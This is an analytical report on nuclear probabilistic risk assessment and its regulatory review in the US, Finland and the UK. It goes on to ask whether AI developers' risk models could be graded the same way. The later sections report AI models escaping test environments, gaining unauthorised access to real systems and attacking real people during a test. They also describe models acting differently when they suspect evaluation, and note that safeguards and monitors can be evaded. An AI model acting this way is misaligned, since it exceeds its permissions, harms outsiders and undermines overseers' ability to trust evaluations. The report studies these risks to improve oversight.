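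Kairos Power received a construction permit in 2023 for Hermes, a small salt-cooled test reactor in Tennessee, without using a strict PRA approach. The older licensing rules do not require a PRA for a construction permit. Kairos instead analysed a hypothetical release intended to be worse than any credible accident, and showed that the doses would stay within the limits. This avoids estimating frequencies without data, but it depends on the analyst being right that no credible accident could be worse. It is also easier to defend for a small test reactor than for a full-size power plant.

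### How much PRA the new rules require

The choice between these approaches was one of the disputes over Part 53, the optional licensing route that the Commission approved in March 2026. NRC (2026) called Part 53 the first new reactor licensing rules since 1989 and expected it to make licensing faster and cheaper. Developers of other reactor types will no longer have to seek exemptions from rules written for water-cooled reactors.

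PRA has a larger role under Part 53 than under the older rules. It is central to classifying equipment and to planning for emergencies and security, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Applicants also propose their own measures of total risk and the levels they intend to meet.

The NRC received 152 submissions containing 915 separate comments on the proposed rule (NRC, 2026). Developers wanted alternatives to PRA, and the agency partly agreed by allowing other systematic ways of evaluating risk. But it would not accept a bounding analysis, which calculates the worst accident, without a wider study of what else could go wrong.

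The developers reasonably argued that a detailed probabilistic risk assessment may add cost without changing any decision if a reactor is so small that even a complete release would do little harm off site. But someone still has to search systematically for accidents to know which one is worst, and a worst-case calculation doesn't show which equipment keeps smaller accidents from getting worse.

Part 53 requires updates to the risk evaluation at least every five years. An existing rule requires holders of a combined construction and operating licence to upgrade their PRAs every four years. Updates matter more for a new type of reactor, because its first years of operation may reveal failures that its designers didn't expect. The NRC could reasonably have required more frequent updates at first and less frequent ones later.

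New York State objected that the public would see only summaries of these evaluations. Operators of existing plants also keep their full PRAs private, but outsiders can read the fixed list of accidents that the deterministic rules require each plant to withstand. When a developer uses its PRA to draw up that list, a summary may not show why the developer left an accident out. Publishing the excluded accidents, with the reasons and estimated frequencies, would answer much of this objection without revealing the whole model.

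### Reusing government approvals

The NRC's new rule on reusing test data from government reactor projects could give developers some operating experience. If the Department of Energy or the Department of War has authorised a reactor, and tests have shown that it can work safely, the developer can cite that authorisation when applying for a commercial licence. The developer must show how the earlier work meets NRC requirements and address any changes in the design, site, hazards or safety assumptions.

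A test reactor can provide useful evidence about physical behaviour, such as whether natural circulation removes enough heat. It provides much less evidence about rare failures. Two years without a particular kind of failure show, with 95% confidence, only that it happens less than about 1.5 times a year. Under the executive order behind the rule, the NRC should not revisit risks the other departments have already addressed, so it is important to know whether they examined an accident closely or simply didn't see it during testing.

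In a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf argue that AI companies' demand for electricity is adding to pressure on governments to weaken established safety practices and reduce regulators' independence. They also warn that unrealistic timetables may push regulators to license unfamiliar designs too quickly.

The NRC finished its review of Kemmerer about eight months before the original target, but that doesn't necessarily mean the review was careless. The staff asked for more information, and the advisory committee publicly identified the main gaps. The greater danger is that the NRC will find it hard to insist on changes later, because TerraPower will probably have built much of the plant by the time the NRC considers the operating licence. Strengthening the containment to withstand a core disruptive accident could then be extremely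 expensive.

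## How other countries review plant risk models

Some regulators outside the United States hold a working copy of each operator's risk model. The NRC normally doesn't, since it relies on a standard and peer review to spare its staff an in-depth review of every PRA. Finland's Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK) and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) both examine the model more directly:

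| | Finland | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the operator have a PSA? | Yes, at every licensing stage | Yes, in practice, as part of a power reactor's safety case | Not at most existing plants |
| Does the regulator get the model? | Yes | Yes, in the reactor design review described below | Not normally |
| Who reviews it? | STUK, after an outside peer review for major licences | ONR, with hired specialists | Mostly industry peer reviewers, with NRC staff checking a sample |
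| Are the numerical targets binding? | On new plants | No | No |

### Finland's shared model

Finland made Level 1 and Level 2 PSAs compulsory in 1984. Since 1988 the PSA has been an official licensing document, which an operator needs to build, run or decommission a plant. *Risk Informing Regulatory Oversight of Nuclear Facilities in Finland* (Soukki and Julin, 2024) describes the system from the perspective of STUK, the Finnish nuclear regulator. STUK's guide YVL A.7, *Probabilistic risk assessment and risk management of a nuclear power plant* (2019), sets out the detailed requirements.

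The PSA has to cover every operating state, and the operator updates it every year. The operator sends STUK the computer model and its documentation. For a construction or operating licence, it also sends an independent peer review of the data and methods.

STUK then does its own detailed review. Soukki and Julin explain that the review is necessary because STUK will depend on the operator's model afterwards. Its staff use the model to test assumptions, judge requests for exemptions and decide which equipment deserves the most inspection. In 1988, STUK began developing its own PSA software, FinPSA, partly for reviewing models.

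Unlike the NRC, STUK doesn't build a second model of each plant. This saves money, but it leaves STUK with no separate model to compare with the operator's. If the operator left out an accident and STUK's reviewers didn't notice, the accident will also be missing from the calculations STUK uses to plan inspections.

All five Finnish reactors now have estimated CDFs below 1 in 100,000 per year. The estimates fell partly because of physical changes to the plants, such as new pipework at Olkiluoto that lets a backup water system work without seawater cooling. Soukki and Julin caution that changes to the models also affect the long-term trend, so we can't tell from the falling estimates alone how much safer the plants became.

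### Limits and objectives

Countries that require similar models can use the results quite differently. Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026), in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, summarise a survey of more than twenty regulators and technical organisations. These are some of the CDF criteria, per reactor per year:

| Country | Existing plants | New plants |
|---|---|---|
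| Finland | Objective of 1 in 100,000 | Limit of 1 in 100,000 |
| Switzerland | Legal limit of 1 in 10,000, and objective of 1 in 100,000 | |
| Netherlands | Limit of 1 in a million | Limit of 1 in a million |
| Canada | Limit of 1 in 10,000 and objective of 1 in 100,000, both set by licensees | Regulator's objective of 1 in 100,000 |
| Japan | Objective of 1 in 10,000 | Same |
| United States | Objective of 1 in 10,000 | Same |

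In Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden, the regulator sets no numerical criteria. Swedish licensees have to choose their own and justify them.

A plant with the average CDF that US licensees report, 5 in 100,000, would meet the American and Japanese objectives. It would be within the Swiss legal limit, but its CDF would be five times the Swiss objective and fifty times the Dutch limit. These comparisons are only fair if the PSAs cover the same hazards, and the Dutch limit is well inside the range where NUREG-1150 advised caution. A strict limit also gives the operator a stronger reason to prefer optimistic assumptions, so it needs a strict review.

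Switzerland also requires that a change add less than 1 in 10 million per year to the CDF, a tenth of the increase that the NRC will consider without asking for the plant's total CDF. Hungary allows no increase.

The Swiss regulator's guideline ENSI-A05 (ENSI 2019) sets one level of scope and quality for every plant's PSA. The model has to cover internal and external events in all operating modes, and be good enough for a list of uses, including judging the plant's overall safety and its operating rules. A Swiss operator therefore has to include fires in its model even if its current request doesn't involve them. The guideline's aim is similar to that of Phase 3 of the NRC's 2004 plan.

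In Canada, the regulator's document REGDOC-2.4.2 becomes binding through the plant's licence. The regulator must accept the operator's methods and computer codes before the operator uses them for the PSA. This could prevent the kind of dispute over new methods that slowed the American fire reviews, but it doesn't show whether the analysts later applied an accepted method badly.

After Fukushima, Japan added an objective that accidents releasing more than 100 terabecquerels of radioactive caesium-137 should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. Operators include PSA results in the safety evaluations they file after restarting a plant. Under the inspection programme Japan began in 2020, the regulator also grades findings by risk, and it checks an operator's PSA before relying on it for this grading.

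### Britain's review of the ABWR

British law requires the operator to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means making every safety improvement whose cost isn't grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The operator argues that it has done this in a safety case, a set of documents that the site licence requires. *Adequacy of probabilistic safety analysis (PSA) modelling and supporting analysis* (2024), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's current guide for its inspectors, says the safety case for a complex, high-hazard plant should include a PSA, but doesn't prescribe methods.

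ONR's numerical targets pair a "basic safety level" with a stricter "basic safety objective". For accidents that kill 100 or more people, the level is 1 in 100,000 per year for the whole site and the objective is 1 in 10 million. A new plant should at least meet the level. Between the level and the objective, the operator has to show that it has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk. Once a plant meets the objective, ONR will generally not spend its own time seeking further improvements.

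From 2013 to 2017, ONR reviewed the UK ABWR, a boiling-water reactor that the Japanese company Hitachi-GE wanted to offer for Wylfa in Wales. Hitachi-GE submitted its first PSA, for internal events at full power, in December 2014. ONR found shortfalls in every technical area it reviewed and doubted that the company had enough qualified people or adequate quality checks. In July 2015 it made the PSA a "Regulatory Issue", a formal warning that the problem could prevent approval of the design.

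According to ONR's *Step 4 Assessment of Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (2017), Hitachi-GE's PSA for the ABWR left initiating events out of its analyses of shutdown and the spent fuel pool, modelled fire and flood only at full power, and was unclear in its treatment of fuel handling. A Hitachi-GE spokesperson quoted in Utility Week's *Regulator raises concerns over safety of Hitachi nuclear reactor* said the issue was about how the company had presented information and did not indicate a problem with the design philosophy. Japan and the US had already licensed the ABWR, and the company was right that a poor PSA doesn't make a reactor unsafe, but the shortfalls ONR described were in the analysis as well as its presentation.

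ONR's *UK ABWR Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (2015) asked for a project plan, more qualified staff, better quality assurance and a complete PSA, including the computer model and its input databases. Hitachi-GE appointed a technical lead with international experience, brought in outside analysts, and set up a peer review against the ASME/ANS standard. It sent new models in stages between September 2015 and December 2016. Hitachi-GE's *Resolution Plan for RI-ABWR-0002* had set a target of closing the issue by October 2016. In February 2017, the inspector's report, ONR's *Assessment of the response to RI-ABWR-0002*, recommended closing it.

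The final results show how much the first submission could not have covered:

| Source of risk | Estimated damage to fuel, per million years |
|---|---|
| Internal events at full power | 0.23 |
| Internal events during shutdown | 0.09 |
| Internal events in the spent fuel pool | 0.42 |
| Fires at full power | 0.50 |
| Internal floods at full power | 1.80 |
| Earthquakes, including shutdown and the fuel pool | 1.22 |
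| **Total** | **4.3** |

Internal events at full power, the subject of the 2014 PSA, make up only about 5% of the total.

### What ONR's reviewers did

ONR checked all the technical areas but examined only a sample of the fault trees, event trees and data in each. The consultancy Jensen Hughes did much of the detailed work. Two other firms reviewed earthquake damage and the strength of the containment, and a part-time specialist from a fourth firm joined ONR's team. ONR's specialists in human factors and other fields reviewed the parts they knew best. The inspector visited Hitachi-GE's offices in Japan in May 2017 to see whether its engineers used the PSA.

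Hitachi-GE did change the design in response to risk findings, at least in the cases the inspector sampled. Fires that could send false signals from a backup building had been the largest contributor to risk, so the company added three-hour fire barriers to the design. This and other revisions cut the estimated frequency of large releases caused by fire from 1.6 to 0.27 per million years.

Part of that reduction came from removing pessimistic assumptions, and the new estimate relied on cable routes and barriers that later designers would have to confirm. The PSA also assumed that emergency cooling would fail if the containment failed, which recalls the 1990s dispute over American boiling-water reactors. ONR noted that the estimated frequency of large releases could be significantly lower if someone showed that the equipment would survive.

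The estimated frequency of accidents killing 100 or more people was 2.1 in a million per year, about a fifth of the basic safety level but 21 times the objective. ONR therefore pressed Hitachi-GE to look for more improvements. It also objected that the company had not specifically considered very rare accidents with very severe consequences, but ONR left that work for later.

ONR concluded that the PSA was adequate for this stage and left eleven findings for the future operator to resolve. ONR uses this category for matters that depend on the site, the operator's choices or the progress of construction, so the findings aren't necessarily defects that the peer reviewers missed. Hitachi later abandoned the Wylfa project, so no operator has had to resolve them.

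The whole design review cost ONR £34.0 million, including contractors, according to ONR (2022). Its later review of a Chinese design, the UK HPR1000, cost £41.9 million. Both figures exclude the companies' own costs. They cover every safety topic, and the share spent on the PSA review is unknown. Assessing an entire new design is also a much bigger job than deciding whether an existing plant can take longer to repair a pump.

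### International guidance and visiting reviewers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes guidance that countries can use instead of writing everything themselves. Its *Development and Application of Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, known as SSG-3 and now in a revised edition, covers accidents up to core damage. SSG-4 continues the analysis to the release of radioactive material. Each national regulator decides whether to make the recommended practices compulsory. The Dutch regulator, ANVS (2020), wrote its own guide to supplement the IAEA guides because Dutch law also requires a Level 3 analysis.

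The IAEA's *Attributes of Full Scope Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment (PSA)* (2016) is closer in purpose to the ASME/ANS standard. It lists general attributes that any PSA should have and special attributes that particular uses need, so a reviewer can judge whether a model is good enough for a given decision. It has less authority than the safety guides. ONR warns its inspectors that the IAEA doesn't routinely update documents of this type, and tells them to check whether the advice still applies.

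A country can also invite the IAEA to send a team of foreign specialists to review a PSA. The service was long known as IPSART and is now one of the agency's Technical Safety Reviews. The team makes recommendations, but the national regulator decides whether to accept the model. The review is probably most useful in a country with one or two plants, where most of the people qualified to review the PSA may either have helped build it or may work for the regulator.

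### Which approach works better

The best test would be to give the same PSA to a peer review team and a regulator's team, then compare the defects they found. The NRC's trial at five plants in 2004 and 2005 came closest to this. The two sets of grades matched closely, which suggests that peer review can replace much of the regulator's routine checking against a standard.

The serious problems ONR found in the first PSA for the ABWR are only limited evidence for direct examination. Hitachi-GE had not yet set up its outside peer review, and competent peer reviewers would probably have found many of the same gaps. A smaller finding is stronger evidence, because the company probably had its peer reviewers in place by then. ONR did its own calculations of radiation doses from accidents outside the reactor and found errors in Hitachi-GE's figures, which the company corrected. Redoing a calculation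 can reveal mistakes that someone reading the documentation would miss.

The two approaches overlap. Finland requires outside peer review, ONR reviews by sampling, and NRC staff can audit any part of a licensee's PRA. ONR had the ABWR model but still asked Hitachi-GE to run many of the tests of alternative assumptions. Hiring specialists doesn't fully separate the regulator from the industry, since Jensen Hughes, which reviewed the ABWR for ONR, also hosted a review for an American licensee.

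The number of plants strongly affects how thoroughly a regulator can review their risk models. Suppose a thorough review takes four person-years and the regulator repeats it every five years. Finland would need four full-time reviewers for its five reactors. The US would need about 54, assuming one operator model for each of the NRC's 67 plant models. Licensees' fees could pay for the reviewers, but experienced ones are scarce.

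A large fleet also makes peer review easier. An American licensee can borrow reviewers from dozens of other plants, and a common standard helps them grade consistently. Finland has only two companies operating power reactors, so independent reviewers often have to come from abroad.

For a small fleet, Finland's system looks better, because the regulator can know each model well and doesn't need to build its own. For a large fleet, leaving routine grading to peer reviewers makes sense, but the regulator should still examine a few models in depth each year, including some that no current request depends on. Otherwise it will learn that a PRA is weak only when a licensee asks to rely on it.

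## Whether AI developers' risk models could be graded the same way

Developers of the most capable AI systems publish risk assessments, but they mostly give the results in words. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the expected harm from known misalignment (AI behaviour that the developer didn't intend) as "low". In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Anthropic's next AI system raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Readers can't tell from these ratings whether the estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold.

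The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts ratings like these. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer may report a score such as "moderate", a matrix of probability and impact, or a numerical range.

Developers also test what their systems can do, for example whether they can find flaws in software. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that the scores from these tests are inputs to a risk model, not its output. The harm a system does also depends on who uses it, against whom, and by what route.

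*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a workbook modelled partly on nuclear PRA. It groups hazards by the AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its means of acting on the world, and the parts of society it could affect. The assessor imagines one of these features at its highest plausible level, holds the others fixed, and asks what harm becomes possible. They then trace how that harm could come about, place its likelihood and severity in broad bands, and record their reasons and doubts at each step.

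Each band may span a factor of ten, which is enough to rank risks, but nuclear licensing often depends on much smaller differences. A change that adds 20% to a plant's CDF would usually leave the plant in the same band.

### Grading a ransomware model

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) goes further and estimates yearly losses in dollars. It models nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, a moderately skilled criminal group breaks into a small company through software exposed to the internet, steals and encrypts its data, and demands a ransom.

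The expected annual loss is the number of groups, times the attempts each makes per year, times the chance of success, times the damage per success. In an invented example, 100 groups each making 50 attempts a year, with a 10% success rate and $200,000 of damage per success, would cause $100 million of losses a year. If AI raised each of the four factors by half, losses would rise about fivefold.

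The team first estimated the factors without AI, from sources such as police and security companies. Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular problems from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Each expert gave a best guess, a range, and their confidence in the range, then discussed the answers with the others and estimated again.

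A rough grading against nuclear requirements, using the lower two capability categories of the ASME/ANS standard, might look like this:

| Element | What the ransomware model contains | Likely grade |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | Attacks per year, for a scenario chosen from lists of attackers, targets and methods | I |
| Sequence structure | One chain of attack steps, all of which must succeed | I |
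| Data | Public reports on attacks without AI; expert estimates of AI's effect | I without AI; not met for AI's effect |
| Human behaviour | Attackers' activity, but not how defenders would respond to AI | Not met |
| Dependence | Each step assumes success at the previous one; no AI safeguards | I for attack steps; not met for safeguards |
| Uncertainty | Experts' ranges carried through to the total; no separate model of extreme losses | II for inputs; I overall |
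| Documentation | Published method, reasoning and a long list of weaknesses | II |

Murray and colleagues' documentation compares well with nuclear practice. They publish the main weaknesses of their work, while nuclear licensees keep most of their peer review reports private. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, sets out the general method.

The choice of scenarios is weaker. The team favoured attacks that were already common and kept only those in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. This is a sensible way to choose nine examples, but a nuclear reviewer would want a record of every scenario the team dropped and why.

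Murray and colleagues ask experts for the chance that an attacker succeeds at each step given success at the one before. This avoids most of the error that comes from multiplying the average success rates for each step. Suppose half of all companies have weak security and half have strong security. At each of four steps, an attacker succeeds 90% of the time against a weak company and 10% of the time against a strong one. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives a 6% chance of completing the attack. The correct answer is about 33%, because an attacker who passes the first step is probably inside a weak company. A reviewer would still have to check that the experts had estimated the chance given success at the previous step, rather than the average.

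The other eight scenarios would receive at least one serious finding. The team didn't have enough experts for them, so it used an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five experts. In two scenarios, AI at 2025 levels appeared to reduce the expected losses. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder the attackers, but part of the reduction came from how these experts described uncertainty.

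Suppose an attack without AI has a 90% chance of causing $100,000 of damage and a 10% chance of causing $2 million, for an average of $290,000. If an estimator gives a narrow range around $100,000 for the same attack with AI, the estimated average falls by almost two-thirds, even if nobody thinks the attack has become less harmful. One solution would be to ask estimators only how much AI multiplies the damage, then multiply the original range by their answer.

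More work could fill some of the gaps in the table. The team says its models could include defenders' responses and the probability that attackers get past an AI system's safeguards. But one nuclear requirement has no real counterpart yet. A nuclear analyst can calculate how much water will keep a core covered, but nobody can calculate how high an AI system must score on a benchmark before a criminal could use it to break into a company. The nearest equivalent would be an experiment comparing attackers with and without AI, which is expensive, impractical for attacks by governments, and limited to existing AI systems.

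### Attackers who adapt

Unlike a failing valve, an attacker looks for the moment when a failure would do the most harm. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 gets past an AI system's safeguards. A criminal who can send 5,000 different prompts has a better than 99% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse or sell it until the developer notices.

The ASME/ANS standard is little help here because it excludes sabotage and terrorism. A standard for AI would need to cover how much time, money and skill it takes to defeat the safeguards, and whether the developer's testers had as much as a real attacker would. Murray and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that attackers have full access to the AI system. This is a reasonable way to estimate the harm that safeguards need to prevent, but it can't show whether they prevent it.

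The AI system may also find its own way past a barrier. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw. Anthropic then searched its own test records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. If the probability that such an environment will hold is estimated from tests of earlier systems, it may not apply to a more capable system.

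### Systems replaced within months

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company released both systems on 9 November, ten weeks after the system card for version 5.1. A nuclear peer review involves four weeks of reading and a week on site, so it would take half that time before the team had finished its report.

The nuclear distinction between maintaining a PRA and upgrading it offers a partial remedy. Reviewers could approve a method once and review it again only when the developer changed it. The ransomware model suits this approach because its experts have already estimated what different benchmark results would mean, so an analyst can enter a new AI system's results without consulting the experts again.

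But the scale stops at the hardest problem the experts considered. Once AI systems can solve all the problems, the risk model gives the same result for every more capable system. Developers may also test a system with less computing time or weaker tools than its users will have, as Ziosi and colleagues point out. Revising the risk model for a new system that does slightly better on the same tests could count as maintenance, but revising it for one with a new kind of ability or different safeguards should count as an upgrade, even if the equations stay the same.

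### No equivalent of core damage

Nuclear analysts can add up very different accident sequences because the sequences all end in core damage. AI could contribute to harms that have no such common end state, including fraud, deaths from a biological weapon, discrimination and loss of human control over AI. Murray and colleagues measure harm in dollars in all nine of their scenarios, including attacks on infrastructure that could kill people.

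Designers of new reactors solved a milder version of this problem by using radiation dose instead. That worked because very different accidents can be compared by the dose they cause, but no common scale covers AI harms such as discrimination and a biological attack.

Developers often use a capability threshold instead, such as being able to help someone with basic training make a known weapon. The NRC similarly uses core damage frequency as a stand-in for cancer risk, but that is an estimate of how often an event will happen. A capability threshold only covers whether a system can do something, so it can't replace an estimate of how often someone will use the system to cause harm.

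It would be better to grade each kind of harm separately, as nuclear reviewers do with hazard groups, and choose an end state for each. For ransomware, the end state might be a loss above a certain amount. The results wouldn't add up to one total, and Ziosi and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable.

### Safeguards that fail together

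An AI developer may train a system to refuse dangerous requests, filter the system's answers, and have another AI system monitor what it does. Multiplying the failure rates of these safeguards would repeat the mistake in the two-pump example, because a request disguised as ordinary programming might get past all three.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that developers typically use one advanced AI system to review another's actions and the text in which it plans them. Monitors that rely on this text share a weakness, because they may all fail if it is misleading. AISI's tests suggest that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

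Nuclear practice would transfer most easily to checking whether safeguards could fail together. A reviewer could ask the developer to list what its safeguards share, such as training data, software or the same underlying AI system, and to test them together. Unlike plant operators, developers can cheaply run thousands of attacks on their safeguards. But Ziosi and colleagues find very little evidence on how well many safeguards work in real use, so the test results may not hold there. Early-warning fire detectors had the same problem when the NRC first let plants count them in their risk models.

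### Judgement in place of failure data

Nuclear analysts also relied on judgement where they had no data. They dealt with this by asking experts in a structured way and replacing the experts' answers as data arrived.

The first half of that remedy is already in use for AI, with mixed results. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts to recruit nine. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The team also checked whether experts who disagreed with the group gave wider ranges, as they should if they recognised that they might be wrong, and found correlations from 0.08 to 0.8. This is a reason to be cautious about weighting experts' estimates by their own confidence, as *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes.

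The simulated experts could not replace additional human experts. In the ransomware scenario, their probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The simulated and human estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

Replacing judgement with data will be harder for AI than it was for pumps in nuclear plants, because criminals don't report failed attacks and victims may hide successful ones. Incidents like those of July 2026 could serve as accident precursors if developers reported them consistently, along with the number of tests they had run, since three incidents in a thousand tests is a much higher rate than three in a million.

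### Systems that suspect a test

Unlike a pump, an AI system might perform better because it recognises that it is being inspected. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the company's automated behaviour tests, the system internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the system behave better or worse, or by how much.

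If it behaved perfectly in those 43% of tests, but would otherwise have behaved as it did in the rest, the true rate of bad behaviour would be about 1.75 times the measured rate. If the share rose to 95%, the true rate would be 20 times the measured rate, and too few tests would remain to estimate it well.

An AI system can also behave worse when it suspects that a situation isn't real. During one of AISI's tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a recreation of the situation in which the system often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the system appears to think that nothing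 is real.

Control room crews also know when they are in a simulator, so analysts of human error must judge how far performance in an exercise carries over to an accident. But a crew generally wants the exercise to be informative, and an AI system with hidden aims might not. A reviewer could require developers to compare how a system behaves when it is more or less suspicious that it is being tested, and to check the results against records of real use. If the developer can't do this, the reviewer should mark the requirement as not met, because no nuclear method corrects for a system behaving differently in tests than in real use.

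### Would a grade help or mislead?

Grading may be most useful when a model's numbers are weak. The Individual Plant Examinations helped licensees find weak points even though their core damage frequencies were hard to compare. A rating of "low" gives a reviewer little to examine without the reasoning behind it. A graded model shows which parts have evidence and, as Murray and colleagues argue, lets experts find exactly where they disagree.

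Grading each requirement separately also shows which decisions a weak model can support. If a security team wants to know which step of an attack AI helps most, an error in the number of criminal groups doesn't matter, because it affects every step equally. But it would matter a great deal to a regulator that had set a limit on total losses.

A model can be useful even when its uncertainty is large. Suppose each of the four factors in the ransomware model has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of the truth. If the errors are independent and lognormal, the total has a 90% chance of being within a factor of nine. The NRC found early PRAs useful despite similar uncertainty.

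The opposing argument is that the experts' errors probably aren't independent. If they overestimate all four factors threefold, the resulting estimate is 81 times too high. The uncertainty range wouldn't show this, but people could trust the number anyway because the model got a good grade. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

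An operating nuclear plant also has deterministic safety margins to fall back on if its PRA is wrong. Touzet and colleagues found both deterministic and probabilistic requirements in all five industries they studied, but they think today's AI systems are too opaque for strong deterministic guarantees. An AI developer that relied on a bad risk model might therefore have no other safeguard.

Grading could also lead developers to focus on the risks that are easiest to model. They might refine their estimates for ransomware, which has past cases to draw on, while giving little attention to new kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't handle entirely new threats. Nuclear PRAs still left out some kinds of accident after decades of work, and AI risk models could easily miss more.

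These objections are convincing against numerical limits on AI risk, at least for now. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. But the objections are much weaker against grading individual requirements, because a "not met" for defenders' behaviour or safeguards makes the total harder to trust blindly. Many requirements don't need numbers. A reviewer could ask Anthropic which scenarios it had excluded and why, which safeguards share a weakness, and which assumption, if changed, would raise its rating above "low".

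## Who would review AI risk models, and what it would take

A reviewer needs the right to ask a developer those questions and the experience to judge the answers. Nuclear reviewers have a detailed standard, a pool of trained peers and shared records of equipment failures. NRC staff also have access to the plant, their own model of it and the power to refuse a request. Governments have recently created some of the legal powers for AI, but most of the rest is missing.

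### What the law lets regulators check

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to deal with risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The voluntary code of practice calls for risk modelling, and developers that sign it send a safety report on each of these advanced models to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules. Developers that don't sign must comply with the Act in some other way.

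Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and request access to them (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models that pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

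These powers resemble the NRC's, but an AI developer can release a system without approval. The AI Office then has to find grounds to intervene, whereas a nuclear licensee can't make its change until the NRC approves it. During a slow review, a nuclear plant carries on under its old licence, while an AI system is already in public use.

The AI Act is also weak on what happens before release. The OpenAI models that escaped from a test environment in July then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It was unclear whether the AI Office could act, because the Act generally exempts testing before release, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*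 (高, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and how they had changed their risk assessments in response.

In the United States, the states have acted first:

| Law | What large developers must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, and report serious incidents | The attorney general can sue, but the law requires no outside review |
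| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Register, publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | A new state office and a unit under the attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Report on risks and undergo a yearly audit of their safety practices | Independent auditors |

New York's law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). The office that will run it is part of the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general set up a separate enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire,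 Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026).

The Illinois law, which the governor signed in July (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026), comes closest to nuclear peer review because it requires a yearly audit by an independent third party (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). But an auditor reviewing safety practices could confirm that a developer did a risk assessment without checking whether the assessment was any good.

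Congress could require stricter review. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to join a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing their most advanced systems. The department already owns the laboratory that builds the NRC's SPAR models. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

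### The standard, the data and the second model

None of these laws has an equivalent to the ASME/ANS standard. Ziosi and colleagues point out that international standards on AI risk management mostly address narrow systems, built for one kind of task. They also find that some new safety practices at frontier developers don't fit established risk management and may undermine it. So an auditor in Illinois will have to decide what makes a risk model good, and another auditor may decide differently.

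A published standard for risk models could matter in court before any regulator enforces it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that American courts already judge negligence by what is reasonable, even if most of an industry does less. It cites a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner because the boat had no working radio, although going without one was common practice. A developer that ignored a published standard might therefore have trouble defending itself after an accident.

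Nuclear experience suggests publishing an AI standard early, while it is still incomplete, and trying it on real cases. Nuclear regulators took about ten years from the first talks about a standard to the end of its trial. An AI standard that took that long would arrive several generations of AI systems too late.

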